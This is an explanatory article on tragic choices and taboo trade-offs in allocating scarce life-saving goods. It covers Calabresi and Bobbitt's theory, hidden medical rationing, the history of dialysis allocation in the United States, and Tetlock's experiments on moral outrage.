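# Tragic choices and the institutional concealment of taboo trade-offs

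## What tragic choices and taboo trade-offs are

A tragic choice is an allocation of a scarce good in which every available method violates a value that the society holds fundamental. The term comes from *Tragic Choices*, a 1978 book by two American law professors, Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt. They set out to explain how societies decide that "suffering shall come to some people and not others" (quoted in *The Frontiersmen*, a 1981 review in the *Modern Law Review*). According to the 1978 Kirkus review of the book, societies soften such choices by repeatedly changing the method of allocation.

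Most of the examples come from medicine. Suppose a hospital has $10 million left for the year and 150 patients who would each benefit from a $100,000 treatment. The hospital can treat 100 of them. The treatment prevents one death for every two people who get it, so about 25 of the 50 untreated patients will die when treatment would have saved them.

Scarcity means that there is less of a good than people need. Sometimes the good itself runs short. During the COVID-19 pandemic, as Newdick, Sheehan and Dunn (2020) describe in *Tragic choices in intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic*, hospitals did not have enough resources for every patient who needed acute care. Donor livers are similar, since money cannot quickly produce another one. The hospital in the example is instead short of money, because somebody set its budget at that level. Wealth alone does not seem to end scarcity. *A Theoretical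 Framework of Implicit Care Rationing in Australian Long‐Term Aged Care* notes that demand for care often exceeds capacity in rich and poor countries alike, and *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge* adds that health systems would probably still have to choose between patients even if they had more money and wasted none of it. Part of the reason is that invention creates new shortages, because a treatment can be in short supply only once it exists.

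The opportunity cost of using a resource is the best alternative use one gives up. Treating the other fifty patients would cost another $5 million, which could otherwise pay for nurses on another ward, a new scanner, or something outside the hospital, such as road repairs.

Rationing means withholding a helpful treatment because there is not enough to go round. *The impact of economic rationalization, prioritization and rationing on job satisfaction*, a survey of retired German physician executives, distinguishes it from rationalization and prioritization. A hospital that replaces an expensive drug with a cheaper one that works as well has become more efficient without withholding anything useful. A hospital that ranks its patients by urgency has set priorities, and this becomes rationing only if the money runs out partway down the list. *Context and scale*, a paper on physicians' part in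 limiting care, argues for dropping the word "rationing" because it starts quarrels and hides what people disagree about, and because physicians have never ordered every possible test. This objection is fair when the word is used loosely, but it is weaker if "rationing" refers only to withholding treatments that the physician believes would be best for the patient.

The hospital could publish a rule that patients with the smallest chance of benefit do not get the treatment, and give the budget as the reason. This is explicit rationing, which means withholding a beneficial treatment under a published rule for doing so. Alternatively, each doctor could quietly steer some patients towards an older drug and tell them that it suits their case. This is hidden rationing, which means withholding a beneficial treatment without presenting it as a refusal for lack of resources. *Hidden bedside rationing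 in the Netherlands* (de Ruijter, Lingsma and colleagues, 2021) classes bedside rationing as hidden when the patient learns neither of the decision to limit care nor of the reason for it.

Much of the medical literature says "implicit" where others say "hidden", and the two words mostly describe the same cases, but not always. The German survey defines implicit rationing by who decides (the individual doctor), while the Dutch one defines it by what the patient finds out. A doctor who decides alone, with no rule to follow, and then tells the patient "there is a better drug and we can't afford it" is rationing implicitly under the German definition but isn't hiding anything.

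### Sacred values and three kinds of trade-off

Publishing the rule is harder because many people do not think lives may be weighed against dollars. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a community treats as infinitely important, so that it cannot be traded for ordinary goods such as money or even compared with them. Sacred values need not be religious. The paper's examples include racial equality and, for radical libertarians, individual autonomy.

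*Human Dignity and Bioethics*, a volume from the President's Council on Bioethics, recounts an old comedy routine in which a mugger demands "Your money or your life!" and Jack Benny, after a long pause, replies that he is thinking. The joke works because nobody is supposed to need time to choose. As Tetlock and his co-authors point out, people compare unlike things in every supermarket and feel no shame about it. But weighing money against a life at all offends people, even though the comparison isn't difficult.

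Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, explain the offence with an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which they call constitutive incommensurability. Two values are incommensurable in this sense if people believe that weighing one against the other damages it. On this view, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in dollars has already become less of a friend, so refusing to calculate is part of holding the value. Hanselmann and Tanner propose, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, that a sacred value can also make a decision easier, because people who hold one refuse to consider trading it off.

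Whether an exchange causes trouble therefore depends on what is being exchanged. A routine trade-off is an exchange between two ordinary goods, as when a hospital pays a firm to clean its floors. A taboo trade-off is an exchange of a sacred value for an ordinary one. In an example that Tetlock and his co-authors invented for one of their experiments, Robert, a hospital administrator, can either save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 that the operation would cost on better equipment and on salaries that attract good doctors. A tragic trade-off is a choice between two sacred values. In the other version of the story, there is one liver for two desperately ill boys, and Robert can save only one of them. Participants judged Robert by very different standards in the two versions.

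A tragic trade-off is a single exchange, whereas a tragic choice is a society's whole predicament over a scarce good. One tragic choice can involve both taboo and tragic trade-offs. When a government decides how many transplants to pay for, it makes a taboo trade-off between lives and money. When a surgeon then picks a patient from the waiting list, the trade-off is tragic because it is between one life and another.

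Which trade-offs count as taboo varies with time and place. Fiske and Tetlock recall that in the American Civil War a wealthy man could pay someone else to serve in his place, although conscription was meant to fall equally on the able-bodied. Most Americans today would think that wrong. Much also depends on how someone describes the exchange. Robert's million dollars would buy equipment that saves patients too. An administrator who said "I can save Johnny, or I can save several people who will come through the door next year" would have turned a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, even though the money would be spent the same way. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people who react with outrage to a taboo trade-off often go along with it once someone has reframed it as routine or tragic. Duller wording can also make people more willing to accept a trade-off. Scientific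 American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes how talk of "costs and benefits" seems to mask what people are exchanging.

Johnny is an identified life, a known person in danger whose survival depends on the decision. Next year's patients are statistical lives, members of a group in which some deaths are expected but nobody can say in advance who will die.

### The implied price of a life

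Go back to the fifty patients whom the hospital turned away. A legislature could have given the hospital another $5 million, which would have prevented about 25 deaths:

$5,000,000 ÷ 25 deaths = $200,000 per death prevented

Suppose it resurfaced some roads instead, making them smoother but no safer. If the legislators had valued preventing a death more than $200,000 worth of smoother road, and had acted on that, they would have given the money to the hospital. Their budget implies a price for a life of at most $200,000. The same legislators may sincerely say that no sum of money is worth a human life.

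A community that refuses to put a price on a life still sets budgets that imply one. Tetlock writes that economists insist nobody can avoid taboo trade-offs when resources are scarce. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* notes in a footnote that what a community declares about a sacred value is an expressed preference, and that its actual choices may reveal a different one.

A spending decision implies a money price for a life only if some of the money goes to things other than saving lives. If the hospital had refused the fifty patients in order to open a stroke unit that prevents forty deaths for the same $5 million, it would have exchanged lives for lives, and the refusal would imply no price in money. Trade-offs between lives and other things arise mainly when governments decide how much to spend on health care and how much on everything else. A hospital manager with a fixed budget can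 therefore say, with some justification, that somebody else set the price.

An implied price also doesn't show what anybody believes. The legislature that would not pay $200,000 per death prevented in the hospital might, in the same session, pay $3 million per death prevented for safer railway crossings. The second price is fifteen times the first, which suggests that nobody applied a single valuation to both. Fiske and Tetlock think it is a fallacy to conclude, as some economists have, that people who divide limited resources must be maximising some overall utility. People treat different parts of life separately and seldom compare across them.

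So it would be wrong to say that the community secretly thinks a life is worth $200,000. But it is still puzzling and uncomfortable that people die for lack of money the community spends on other things, and that an official who explained this plainly might well lose her job.

### Deciding openly, deciding out of sight, and not noticing

A community can make such a trade-off openly, by setting a rule, publishing it, explaining it and accepting the public's anger. It can also make the trade-off out of public view, so that only the people deciding know about it. Or it can make the trade-off without noticing that it has decided anything. Fiske and Tetlock agree with economists that individuals and societies constantly make trade-offs and have to, but they add that very few of these involve any reflection and even fewer are public.

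Custom can keep people from noticing a trade-off. In Fiske and Tetlock's example, most European and American families took it for granted for generations that wives would look after the children at home. That arrangement meant lost earnings and careers, but hardly anyone thought of it as a choice. Once paid work outside the home became a visible alternative, couples had to face a hard trade-off that had existed all along. New institutions and new technology often expose trade-offs in this way, by disrupting the habits that had hidden them.

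All three ways of deciding appear on a small scale in the Dutch survey. Of 203 physicians in internal medicine, 129 had at some time prescribed a cheaper treatment when a more effective and more expensive one was available. Of the 136 who were asked whether they tell the patient in such cases, 16 said always and 32 said never. Telling one patient is much less open than publishing a rule. A few physicians said they knew too little about prices to take them into account, but their prescriptions still used money that was then unavailable for other patients. Only 18% of the physicians who received the survey completed it, so the proportions are a poor guide to Dutch medicine as a whole.

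Concealment is any arrangement that keeps a trade-off from being seen as one, whether or not anyone intends it. It differs from lying because everyone in the arrangement may be telling the truth. A doctor who says "this drug works well for most people" may be right, but the patient still does not learn that a better one exists. Fiske and Tetlock describe committees that make life-and-death allocations and that most of the public has never heard of. Such a committee need not make any statement, let alone a false one. Fiske and Tetlock state explicitly that they do not accuse these decision-makers of doing anything immoral.

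Concealment need not be planned either. Suppose a hospital's finance office sees only spending totals, while its doctors treat patients without seeing prices. The finance office cuts the drug budget by 3%, so the pharmacy removes the most expensive drugs from its list. A doctor then prescribes the best drug on the list, and the patient gets the second-best drug in existence. The finance office, pharmacy and doctor have each done their ordinary jobs honestly, without any of them seeing the whole trade-off.

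Concealment also differs from inattention, though the two often go together. Concealment is a feature of an arrangement rather than a person, so it can keep even attentive people from noticing something. A doctor who never looks at the price printed beside each drug is inattentive, but only until somebody points the prices out. If the hospital's ordering screen leaves the prices off, the screen conceals them, even if its designer only wanted a tidier page.

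Defining concealment this broadly is practical because motives are hard to prove, while an investigator can usually establish what the people affected by a decision could have found out. But the term could then apply to everything, since any division of labour hides something from somebody. It is useful only for exchanges that people would recognise as trade-offs, and might object to, if they saw them in full.

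A similar question arises about artificial intelligence. Suppose someone proposed letting a machine make the final decisions about who gets medical care because it would be quicker and cheaper. Many people might refuse outright and treat human authority over such matters as a sacred value that should not be traded for convenience. (Whether people do hold it sacred is an empirical question.) They could still lose that authority under arrangements that appear to preserve it. For example, an official might sign every decision but have no time, information or power to change it, which makes her signature only nominal human review.

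## How Calabresi and Bobbitt explain the allocation of scarce life-saving goods

*Tragic Choices* began as lectures that Calabresi gave in 1973. Its main example is haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood of someone whose kidneys have failed. Syrett (2009), in *Rationing and the Problem of Legitimacy*, notes that Calabresi and Bobbitt regard dialysis machines as the "paradigmatic" tragic choice, although they also discuss conscription and the right to have children.

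### How many places, and who gets them

Calabresi and Bobbitt split the allocation of a scarce life-saving good into two decisions. The first-order decision is how much of the good there will be, and the second-order decision is who gets it. Writers on health policy make a similar distinction between macroallocation and microallocation. In *Introduction to Rationing*, for example, Marmor and Blustein contrast deciding how many beds a region will have for open-heart surgery with deciding which patients will have the operation.

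Suppose that 1,000 people in a region need dialysis and that anyone who goes without it will die. A year of treatment costs $30,000 per patient, which is roughly what it cost in the United States in the early 1980s. The regional health board votes $24 million for dialysis:

$24,000,000 ÷ $30,000 per patient = 800 places

Another 200 places would have cost $6 million. At the board's meeting, the decision looks like ordinary budgeting. Dialysis is listed with items such as building repairs and vaccines, and the members are probably comparing each figure with last year's. They have not met the patients, and they cannot know which ones will miss out because nobody has chosen yet. A member who votes for the $24 million can truthfully say that she voted to treat 800 people.

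A few weeks later, a committee of doctors has to go through 1,000 files and put 200 aside. The choice looks like a verdict on named people. A woman who does not get a place can ask why the man in the next bed got one, and any answer compares the two. If the committee replies that he has young children, it has said that parents take priority.

The committee decides who dies, but it cannot change the number of deaths, which the board has already set at 200. Even so, most of the anger will probably fall on the committee.

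Separating the two decisions also makes the scarcity seem like a fact of nature. The board can truthfully say that it set a budget and left medical questions to doctors, and the committee can truthfully say that it had only 800 places. But the board could have changed that number by moving $6 million, whereas the committee has to accept it, much as a transplant surgeon has to accept the number of livers available that week. When a patient dies, her family sees the disease and a ward where every machine is in use, but not what the $6 million bought instead.

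Calabresi and Bobbitt think societies have a reason to prefer deaths that look like misfortune, because these do less damage to the belief that life is beyond price than deaths that somebody chose. Where a society's institutions rest on that belief, they write, "a refusal to save lives is horribly costly" (quoted in Mehlman 1997, *Rationing Expensive Lifesaving Medical Treatments*).

Mehlman also describes real first-order decisions that resemble the board's. American hospitals generally built enough intensive care for only 80 to 90% of the patients who might need it, so the rest would either be left out or take the place of someone already there. Over eight months, George Washington University Hospital refused 23 patients, mainly because it was short of nurses. Staff on duty could not change the shortage that night, but someone had decided months earlier how many nurses to hire and what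 to pay them.

Calling a treatment "experimental" can also hide a first-order decision. Medicare, the American federal health insurance programme, does not pay for treatments it classes as experimental. In November 1979 the agency in charge agreed to pay for heart transplants only at Stanford, and nine months later it stopped, saying that it lacked the information to set general rules. The government estimated that about half of Stanford's patients had lived longer because of the operation. The agency said that the questions it could not answer included cost-effectiveness and the long-term economic consequences. So the decision was at least partly about money, though "experimental" sounds like a purely medical finding. Mehlman mentions a man who helped to allocate dialysis machines in the 1960s and justified this in the same way.

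Marmor and Blustein cite *Tragic Choices* when they separate a true shortage, such as that of organs, from one that money could end, such as a month's wait for a clinic's only mammography machine. They complain that commentators called Oregon's plan to ration medical care inevitable on the grounds that the state's budget for poor patients could not grow. They argue that the commentators should have asked whether the state was too poor to pay for decent care. Mehlman points out that a large enough reward might bring in more organ donors, so even the organ shortage depends partly on a decision not to pay them.

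Some people recommend deliberately separating the two decisions. Mehlman quotes the legal scholar Blumstein, who argued in 1976 that officials who hear individual patients' claims should have no power over the total, because seeing identifiable patients would make them too inclined to reopen the budget. Mehlman objects that the budget decision then leaves out the expense and harm of choosing between patients. Hearings and lawsuits cost money, patients stop trusting their doctors, and the future earnings of those who die are lost. A board that ignores all this could spend more on rationing a treatment than it would have spent on providing it. The objection is fair, but Mehlman admits that nobody can measure most of these effects.

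### Four ways of choosing

According to Kirkus Reviews, Calabresi and Bobbitt examine four methods of allocation: markets, politically responsible bodies, lotteries, and tradition or custom. They find that each fails.

The region could sell its 800 places. The price would rise until only 800 people were willing and able to pay, so no official would have to turn anyone away. This hides the selection very well, because each loser seems to have declined to buy. A few may have done so, like the patient Mehlman imagines who would rather spend the money on a cruise round the world than on another year attached to a machine. But a patient without money has not made that choice. Markets therefore offend the belief that every life has equal worth, and they fail when people notice that survival has a price. In September 1983 the press reported that a Virginia doctor was planning a company to arrange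 kidney sales. Within about three weeks, Congressman Albert Gore had introduced a bill to make selling a human organ a felony, punishable by up to five years in prison.

An accountable political body, such as a legislature or an agency that answers to one, would have to choose patients by public standards and defend those standards. This hides the choice less than a market does, although hearings and regulations can spread responsibility so widely that no one member seems to have decided anything. But any standard that picks 800 people out of 1,000 is an official statement about whose life matters more. In 1966 a physician named Shatin proposed using opinion surveys to draw up an "Index of Human Social Value", with entries for economic productivity, family responsibilities, antisocial behaviour and contributions to culture. Such an index would be offensive and also very hard to apply, as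 Mehlman shows by asking whether a famous novelist deserves to live more than a famous poet.

A fixed standard does not avoid the problem. Mehlman gives the example of ten machines and eleven patients. A rule that excludes people with serious criminal convictions would exclude no one if all eleven had clean records. Officials could keep adjusting the standard until exactly ten people passed, but then the budget would have determined the standard. If the standard is "medically suitable", hardly anyone will notice the adjustment, and the eleventh patient will hear that she is unsuitable without learning that there were too few machines.

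Public standards are easier to defend when everybody shares a goal. When penicillin was scarce during the Second World War, soldiers with venereal disease could return to the fighting at once, so they got it before soldiers with combat wounds. A peacetime health minister would be unlikely to announce such a rule.

A lottery would give each of the 1,000 patients an 80% chance, and nobody would have to judge them. In *United States v. Holmes* (1842), a case about a sailor who threw passengers out of an overloaded longboat, the court recommended drawing lots as the fairest way to choose. But a lottery hides the first-order decision, because people argue about whether the draw was fair and forget to ask why there were only 800 places. A lottery also conflicts with the belief that differences between people should count, since a mother of five has the same chance as a man who will die of something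 else next month. Calabresi and Bobbitt also think that it leaves the losers feeling helpless and depersonalised, writing that "the chance that lotteries give is a computer chance, not a human one."

Elster (1987), in *Taming Chance*, looks instead at the people who have to decide. To hold a lottery, they must admit that they have run out of reasons, which few people like to do: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason". A committee that spends three evenings comparing two nearly identical patients might be an example of such a ritual. Elster's explanation is compatible with Calabresi and Bobbitt's, but it suggests that the dislike of lotteries is partly a weakness, whereas their objection suggests that people are right to dislike them.

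Elster also notes that somebody has to decide whether to hold a lottery and who may enter. The entry rules can reintroduce the judgements about merit that a lottery is supposed to avoid. In Georgia's land lottery of 1832, for example, each citizen got one chance, while orphans, veterans of the Revolutionary War and heads of families got two.

Like a lottery, first come, first served treats everyone's claim as equal. Mehlman reports that some writers prefer it because hospitals already use it and a patient can find out at once where she stands. A queue probably hides more than a lottery does, because the person in place 801 seems to have died waiting, without anyone having to refuse her.

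Custom is the last of the four methods. The region might announce no method, and its doctors might go on referring the sort of patient they have always thought suitable. Custom can hide both decisions, even from the people making them, as it did with the childcare arrangements that Fiske and Tetlock describe. It also spares everybody from saying openly that one life is worth more than another. But customs carry prejudices, so the unequal treatment becomes visible as soon as somebody counts who gets treated. Mehlman warns that doctors who think they are applying medical criteria may favour patients who resemble themselves. Medical criteria leave much room for this. When researchers asked 25 British kidney specialists to choose 30 patients out of 40, they unanimously accepted only 13 and unanimously rejected none.

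Custom works as a way of allocating scarce goods only while nobody asks for the reason behind it. It is also of little use for allocating a new machine, because no customs exist for it.

### Juries and corrected markets

Since none of the four methods works alone, Calabresi and Bobbitt turn to mixtures. One is a jury-like body. Jurors are ordinary citizens who return a verdict without giving reasons, and voters cannot remove them. Calabresi and Bobbitt call such a body "aresponsible", meaning it is not accountable for its decisions in the way a legislature is.

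The region could set up 20 panels of citizens, give each of them 50 files, and ask each to choose 40 patients. The panels could take account of the mother of five, which a lottery cannot do, without publishing a general rule about mothers, as a legislature would have to. This hides the standard, but it also makes decisions less consistent. Two almost identical patients may go to different panels and get opposite answers, and the one turned away has no stated reason to challenge. The standard may not stay hidden, either. If the panels turn away 10% of applicants with jobs and 40% of those without, anyone who collects the results can work out roughly what the rule is.

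Another mixture is a market corrected for differences in wealth. If a place cost each patient a tenth of their wealth, someone with $20,000 would pay $2,000 and someone with $2 million would pay $200,000. Willingness to pay would then depend more on how much people want the treatment and less on how rich they are. But the poorer patient might need that $2,000 for next month's rent, while the richer one would still have $1.8 million. The region would also have to investigate every patient's finances, and it would still be selling survival. Mehlman mentions milder proposals, such as subsidising poor patients or making rich ones sponsor treatment for somebody else.

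### Why societies change methods

Calabresi and Bobbitt do not expect the mixtures to last either. Every method serves some values at the expense of others, and people go on caring about the neglected ones. They collect cases, complain, and eventually get a reform. The reform serves the neglected value at the expense of a different one, so the complaints start again. Kirkus Reviews describes the result as a cycle. Changing the method helps in itself, because a new method has few known victims and adopting it shows that the society never entirely gave up the value neglected under the old one.

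American conscription is a rough illustration. In the Civil War, a man could pay to avoid service. In the Vietnam War, local boards decided who could defer it, and critics said the boards favoured students and the well connected. The government then introduced a lottery, and since 1973 it has relied on paid volunteers, which is a return to a market. Elster reports that poor mixing spoiled the 1970 lottery draw, as it had in 1940, when no number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The 1971 draw was properly mixed. Poor mixing is a serious flaw because fairness is the main advantage of a lottery. But complaints can't fully explain the changes in method, because wars also ended and armies changed over this period.

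Honesty is one of the values in conflict. Concealment can protect the beliefs that people have equal worth and that life has no price, but it sacrifices honesty, and people resent that too when they find out. Exposure often prompts the next change in the method of allocation. Calabresi and Bobbitt do not treat honesty as a rule that overrides all other values, so their account leaves open whether subterfuge is sometimes justified.

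In his next book, about outdated statutes, Calabresi argued that judges were already updating old laws by subterfuge and asked whether they should have the power to do it openly. Hutchinson and Morgan's *Calabresian Sunset* (1982) reports that he favoured candour, "with some reservations". In 1985 he returned to concealed trade-offs with a thought experiment, recounted in Hackney's *Guido Calabresi and the Construction of Contemporary American Legal Theory* (2014). An evil deity offers a society a gift that will make life more enjoyable, in return for the horrible deaths of 1,000 people a year, picked at random. Calabresi's point is that cars come on similar terms, except that the deity states the terms in advance.

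### Dialysis in the United States

Dialysis was of little use for permanent kidney failure until 1960, because doctors had to puncture the patient's arteries and veins for every session. That year Belding Scribner invented a short tube that stayed in place between an artery and a vein, with a valve that could connect to the machine. Patients who would have died could now stay alive with a few sessions a week. Mehlman recounts that this created an enormous demand for machines that hospitals did not have. A machine cost about $3,000 and a session as much as $300.

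The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center had to choose between patients, and according to The New York Review of Books, a lay committee decided who could use the machines. The criteria included age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation, emotional stability, "past performance and future potential", and the names of references.

In November 1962 *Life* magazine published an article about the committee titled "They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies". An outcry followed, and the committee became known as the "Seattle God Committee". Critics accused it of preferring scout leaders and Sunday school teachers. Two of them, Sanders and Dukeminier, wrote in a law review that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys".

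The committee resembled the jury-like body that Calabresi and Bobbitt describe, whose main advantage is that it need not state its criteria publicly. The article removed that advantage by printing the committee's criteria. The committee then had to defend a public standard, as a legislature would, though voters had not asked it to set one.

Other places used other methods at the same time, so markets, custom and committees operated side by side and the four methods did not follow one another in any neat order. Almost anyone who could pay for dialysis could get it, though few people acknowledged this openly. Some patients paid a doctor to buy a machine, which the doctor could then charge other patients to use. At least one centre instead counted wealth against an applicant, reasoning that a rich person's family would cope better with the death. Centres routinely turned away people above or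 below certain ages as medically unsuitable. According to one report, the people refused treatment in the late 1960s included a prostitute, a drug peddler and a psychotic patient who had escaped from a prison hospital.

Mehlman says there are no reliable estimates of how many people died for lack of a machine, partly because doctors often attributed these deaths to heart failure or some other complication. One newspaper account suggested there were as many as 5,500 in 1970 alone. The records therefore hid the size of the shortage, presumably without anybody intending it.

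Patients began to lobby Congress. In November 1971 a man from New York testified before the House Ways and Means Committee and underwent dialysis in front of its members, which apparently helped persuade Representative Wilbur Mills to support changing the law. Medicare already covered kidney patients over 65. The Social Security Amendments of 1972 extended it to nearly all younger patients, mostly by classing them as disabled. Medicare paid 80% of the charges at a dialysis centre, and patients or their other insurance paid the rest.

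This ended most of the choosing between patients. Congress did not find a better second-order method. It changed the first-order decision so that there was almost nobody left to refuse, as if the health board in the example had found its other $6 million. The people on the machines changed a great deal, as Mehlman's figures show:

| Share of US dialysis patients | 1967 | 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 25% | 50.8% |
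| Black | 7% | 34.9% |
| Separated, divorced or widowed | 5% | 25.2% |
| Junior high school education or less | 10% | 28.7% |
| Income below the poverty level | 9% | 36% |

Medicare removed the price and the committees at the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the figures which of them had kept people out. Doctors may also have become more willing over those eleven years to refer patients they would once have thought unsuitable. The 1967 column therefore cannot be taken as a record of the committees' prejudices, though Mehlman comes close to reading it that way.

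The programme cost much more than Congress expected. Estimates at the time were around $75 million for the first year and $250 million for the fourth, but the actual costs were about $150 million and $360 million. By 1982 it cost $1.8 billion a year, including transplants. Several of its main supporters in Congress had expected better technology to lower the cost. Congress may therefore have believed it was avoiding a tragic choice quite cheaply, without having decided that these lives were worth any price.

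The money did not end scarcity elsewhere either. Patients who needed a new heart or liver still depended on whether Medicare or somebody else would pay. In 1983 Congress ordered the armed forces to provide liver transplants for the families of servicemen, after the press covered an army captain's efforts to get one for his small daughter.

### Objections to the book

Reviewers found the book hard to read. *The Frontiersmen* describes the footnotes as clear but the text as opaque, and Hutchinson and Morgan call the book original but "dense and difficult in parts". The difficulty matters because it can be unclear what exactly Calabresi and Bobbitt are claiming. Jones, in *Impossible Choices*, a paper for a symposium in which Calabresi took part, finds ambiguities and shifts of position in their account of choice. He traces these to metaphysical assumptions that they never state and may not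 have fully recognised. The word "society" is similarly unclear. In the dialysis example, no person or committee ever chose to let 200 people die, though it is natural to say that the region did.

Kirkus Reviews also complains that the book has no theoretical framework for dealing with the tension between a society's values and its methods. This is partly fair. Calabresi and Bobbitt explain why every method fails, but they offer no way to compare how badly each one fails, which a hospital with 800 places would want to know.

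The other complaint is that Calabresi and Bobbitt never ask whether a society should refuse some inventions because of the inequality they bring, as the social critic Ivan Illich had suggested. Dialysis partly supports this complaint, since Seattle needed no committee until Scribner made his tube. But without the tube, the patients who got treatment would have died along with those who did not. Illich's suggestion seems more plausible for treatments that achieve little and use up money that would do more good elsewhere.

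A more serious difficulty is that the theory is hard to test. Calabresi and Bobbitt say that societies drop a method because of the values it neglects, but they do not say when this will happen or which method should come next. Almost any history therefore fits, including one in which a society keeps the same method for fifty years. Dialysis is not an independent test, because they used it to build the theory, and even it fits imperfectly. Ten years passed between the *Life* article and the 1972 law, which may owe less to disgust at the Seattle committee than to organised patients and an optimistic cost estimate. Medicare's coverage of kidney failure has also lasted for more than half a century. A defender can reply that dialysis fell outside the theory once Congress ended the scarcity, but then the theory applies only where nobody finds the money to do so.

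Some of its narrower claims are easier to check. If Calabresi and Bobbitt are right, people will blame the committee that picks the 200 patients more than the board that sets the budget, even when they know the board determined the number of deaths. Support for a method should also fall once its criteria are published. A researcher could test the claim about blame by describing the board to one group and the committee to another, then asking each group how angry they are at the body described to them.

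## Experiments on how people react to taboo trade-offs

Suppose the chair of the health board in the dialysis example told a public meeting, "Another 200 places would have cost $6 million, and we preferred to spend it on repairs." She would be accurately describing an ordinary budget decision, and 200 families would learn what the board had bought instead of treatment for their relatives. If Calabresi and Bobbitt are right, she would suffer much more for saying this than a colleague who said only that the dialysis budget is $24 million.

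Fiske and Tetlock expect officials to know this and to protect themselves by putting the decision off, passing it to somebody else, or describing it so vaguely that nobody can tell what they gave up. Setting out the competing considerations honestly is "likely to be the least effective strategy" for an official who wants to survive politically, or just keep the peace. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea by describing the decisions of invented officials to volunteers and measuring how angry the volunteers get.

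### The sacred-value protection model

Tetlock and colleagues call their explanation the sacred-value protection model. They assume that people who share a sacred value want to defend it and to show themselves and each other that they still hold it. When somebody treats the value as if it had a price, these people respond with moral outrage and moral cleansing.

Moral outrage combines a harsh judgement of the offender's character, feelings such as anger and contempt, and a wish to punish. This wish extends to people who fail to punish the offender, so a board member who declined to criticise the chair might be punished too.

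Moral cleansing means doing something that reaffirms the value, such as volunteering for a cause that protects it. Tetlock and his co-authors predict that people will do this even if they have done nothing wrong, because merely considering a taboo trade-off makes them feel tainted. In most versions of the older theory of cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable only after they have acted against their beliefs.

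Constitutive incommensurability, Raz's idea that comparing certain values destroys one of them, explains why merely considering a trade-off should do harm. More thought usually helps when a comparison is only difficult. Someone who can't choose between two flats can visit both again. But if a man wonders whether a pay rise is worth more than his marriage, to adapt Raz's own example, he becomes a worse husband the longer he wonders. Tetlock and his co-authors therefore predict that people will be angrier at an official the longer they believe she considered a taboo trade-off, even if she rejected it.

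The model does not specify which values are sacred. For that, Fiske and Tetlock use Fiske's theory that people organise their relationships in four ways:

- **Communal sharing:** members of a group give what they can and take what they need, as most families do at dinner.
- **Authority ranking:** people defer to those above them, as soldiers do.
- **Equality matching:** people keep things even, for example by taking turns to host dinner or by giving each citizen one vote.
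- **Market pricing:** people compare things by ratios, usually prices.

People are outraged when somebody applies market pricing to a relationship that they think belongs under one of the other three models. Selling a child violates communal sharing, bribing an official violates authority ranking, and buying a vote violates equality matching. Offering to pay one's host for dinner is a milder violation of equality matching. But a shopkeeper who does the reverse, applying communal sharing to a market relationship by giving bread to a hungry customer, will probably seem kind.

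Many people seem to treat medicine as a matter of communal sharing. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock surveyed 1,975 adults for *From the Commercial to the Communal* (2012), and 86% thought need should determine the price of medication. However, 56% thought the same about software, so the question may have led people to agree.

### Activists judge what people may buy

For their first experiment, between 1991 and 1994, Tetlock and his co-authors recruited 127 students from campus political groups. They could clearly classify 90 of them as liberals (34), conservatives (30), Marxist socialists (14) or libertarians (12). Each student imagined having the power to allow or ban various transactions. Five were routine, such as buying food or paying a doctor. Nine were taboo, including buying organs, votes or adoption rights for orphans, and paying someone else to serve one's prison sentence.

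The students rated each transaction on seven-point scales. They said how angry it made them, for example, and how cruel or crazy they thought someone would have to be to permit it. Average outrage was 4.48 for the taboo transactions and 2.68 for the routine ones. The paper gives no standardised effect sizes, but readers can work out one common measure, partial eta squared, from the reported F statistic and its error degrees of freedom:

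26.32 ÷ (26.32 + 73) ≈ 0.27

The difference between taboo and routine trade-offs accounts for about 27% of the variation that remains after setting aside the other factors in the analysis, which is a large effect by the usual standards of psychology.

Reactions varied widely around the average, including by political ideology. Libertarians hardly minded the taboo transactions, whereas socialists disliked even the routine ones more than any other group did. Liberals objected more than conservatives to paying doctors and lawyers. In their written comments, libertarians mostly directed their anger at "moral busy bodies" who invent reasons to regulate other people. The sample included only 12 libertarians, however, so it is weak evidence about libertarians in general.

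To measure moral cleansing, the researchers asked students whether they would help to fight a fictitious ballot proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half got this question before reading the list of transactions and half afterwards. Average willingness among liberals was 4.35 before the list and 5.68 after it, and among conservatives it was 4.48 and 5.46. The order made no difference to libertarians, who didn't want to help, or to socialists, who were keen to help either way.

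This fits the prediction that reading about taboo trade-offs makes people feel tainted. But the list may instead have persuaded students that somebody was seriously trying to legalise baby sales, which would make the campaign seem more urgent. Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge this explanation, and the first experiment can't rule it out.

### How long Robert thought about it

The second experiment used the taboo and tragic versions of the story about Robert, the hospital administrator, and Johnny, the boy who needs a liver. Robert either found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it very difficult and made it only after much thought. He then either saved Johnny or did not. This gives eight versions of the story, and each of the 228 participants read one of them. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was as follows:

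| What Robert chose | Quick, easy decision | Slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo version: the hospital's other needs | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Taboo version: Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Tragic version: the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Tragic version: Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

In the taboo version, people judged Robert most favorably when he saved Johnny without hesitating. If he thought about it for a long time first, outrage more than doubled, even though Johnny still got his liver. In the tragic version, people thought better of Robert if he deliberated for a long time, whichever boy he chose, presumably because it showed that he took both lives seriously. After long thought, Robert attracted slightly more outrage for giving up the money to save Johnny than for letting one boy die to save another.

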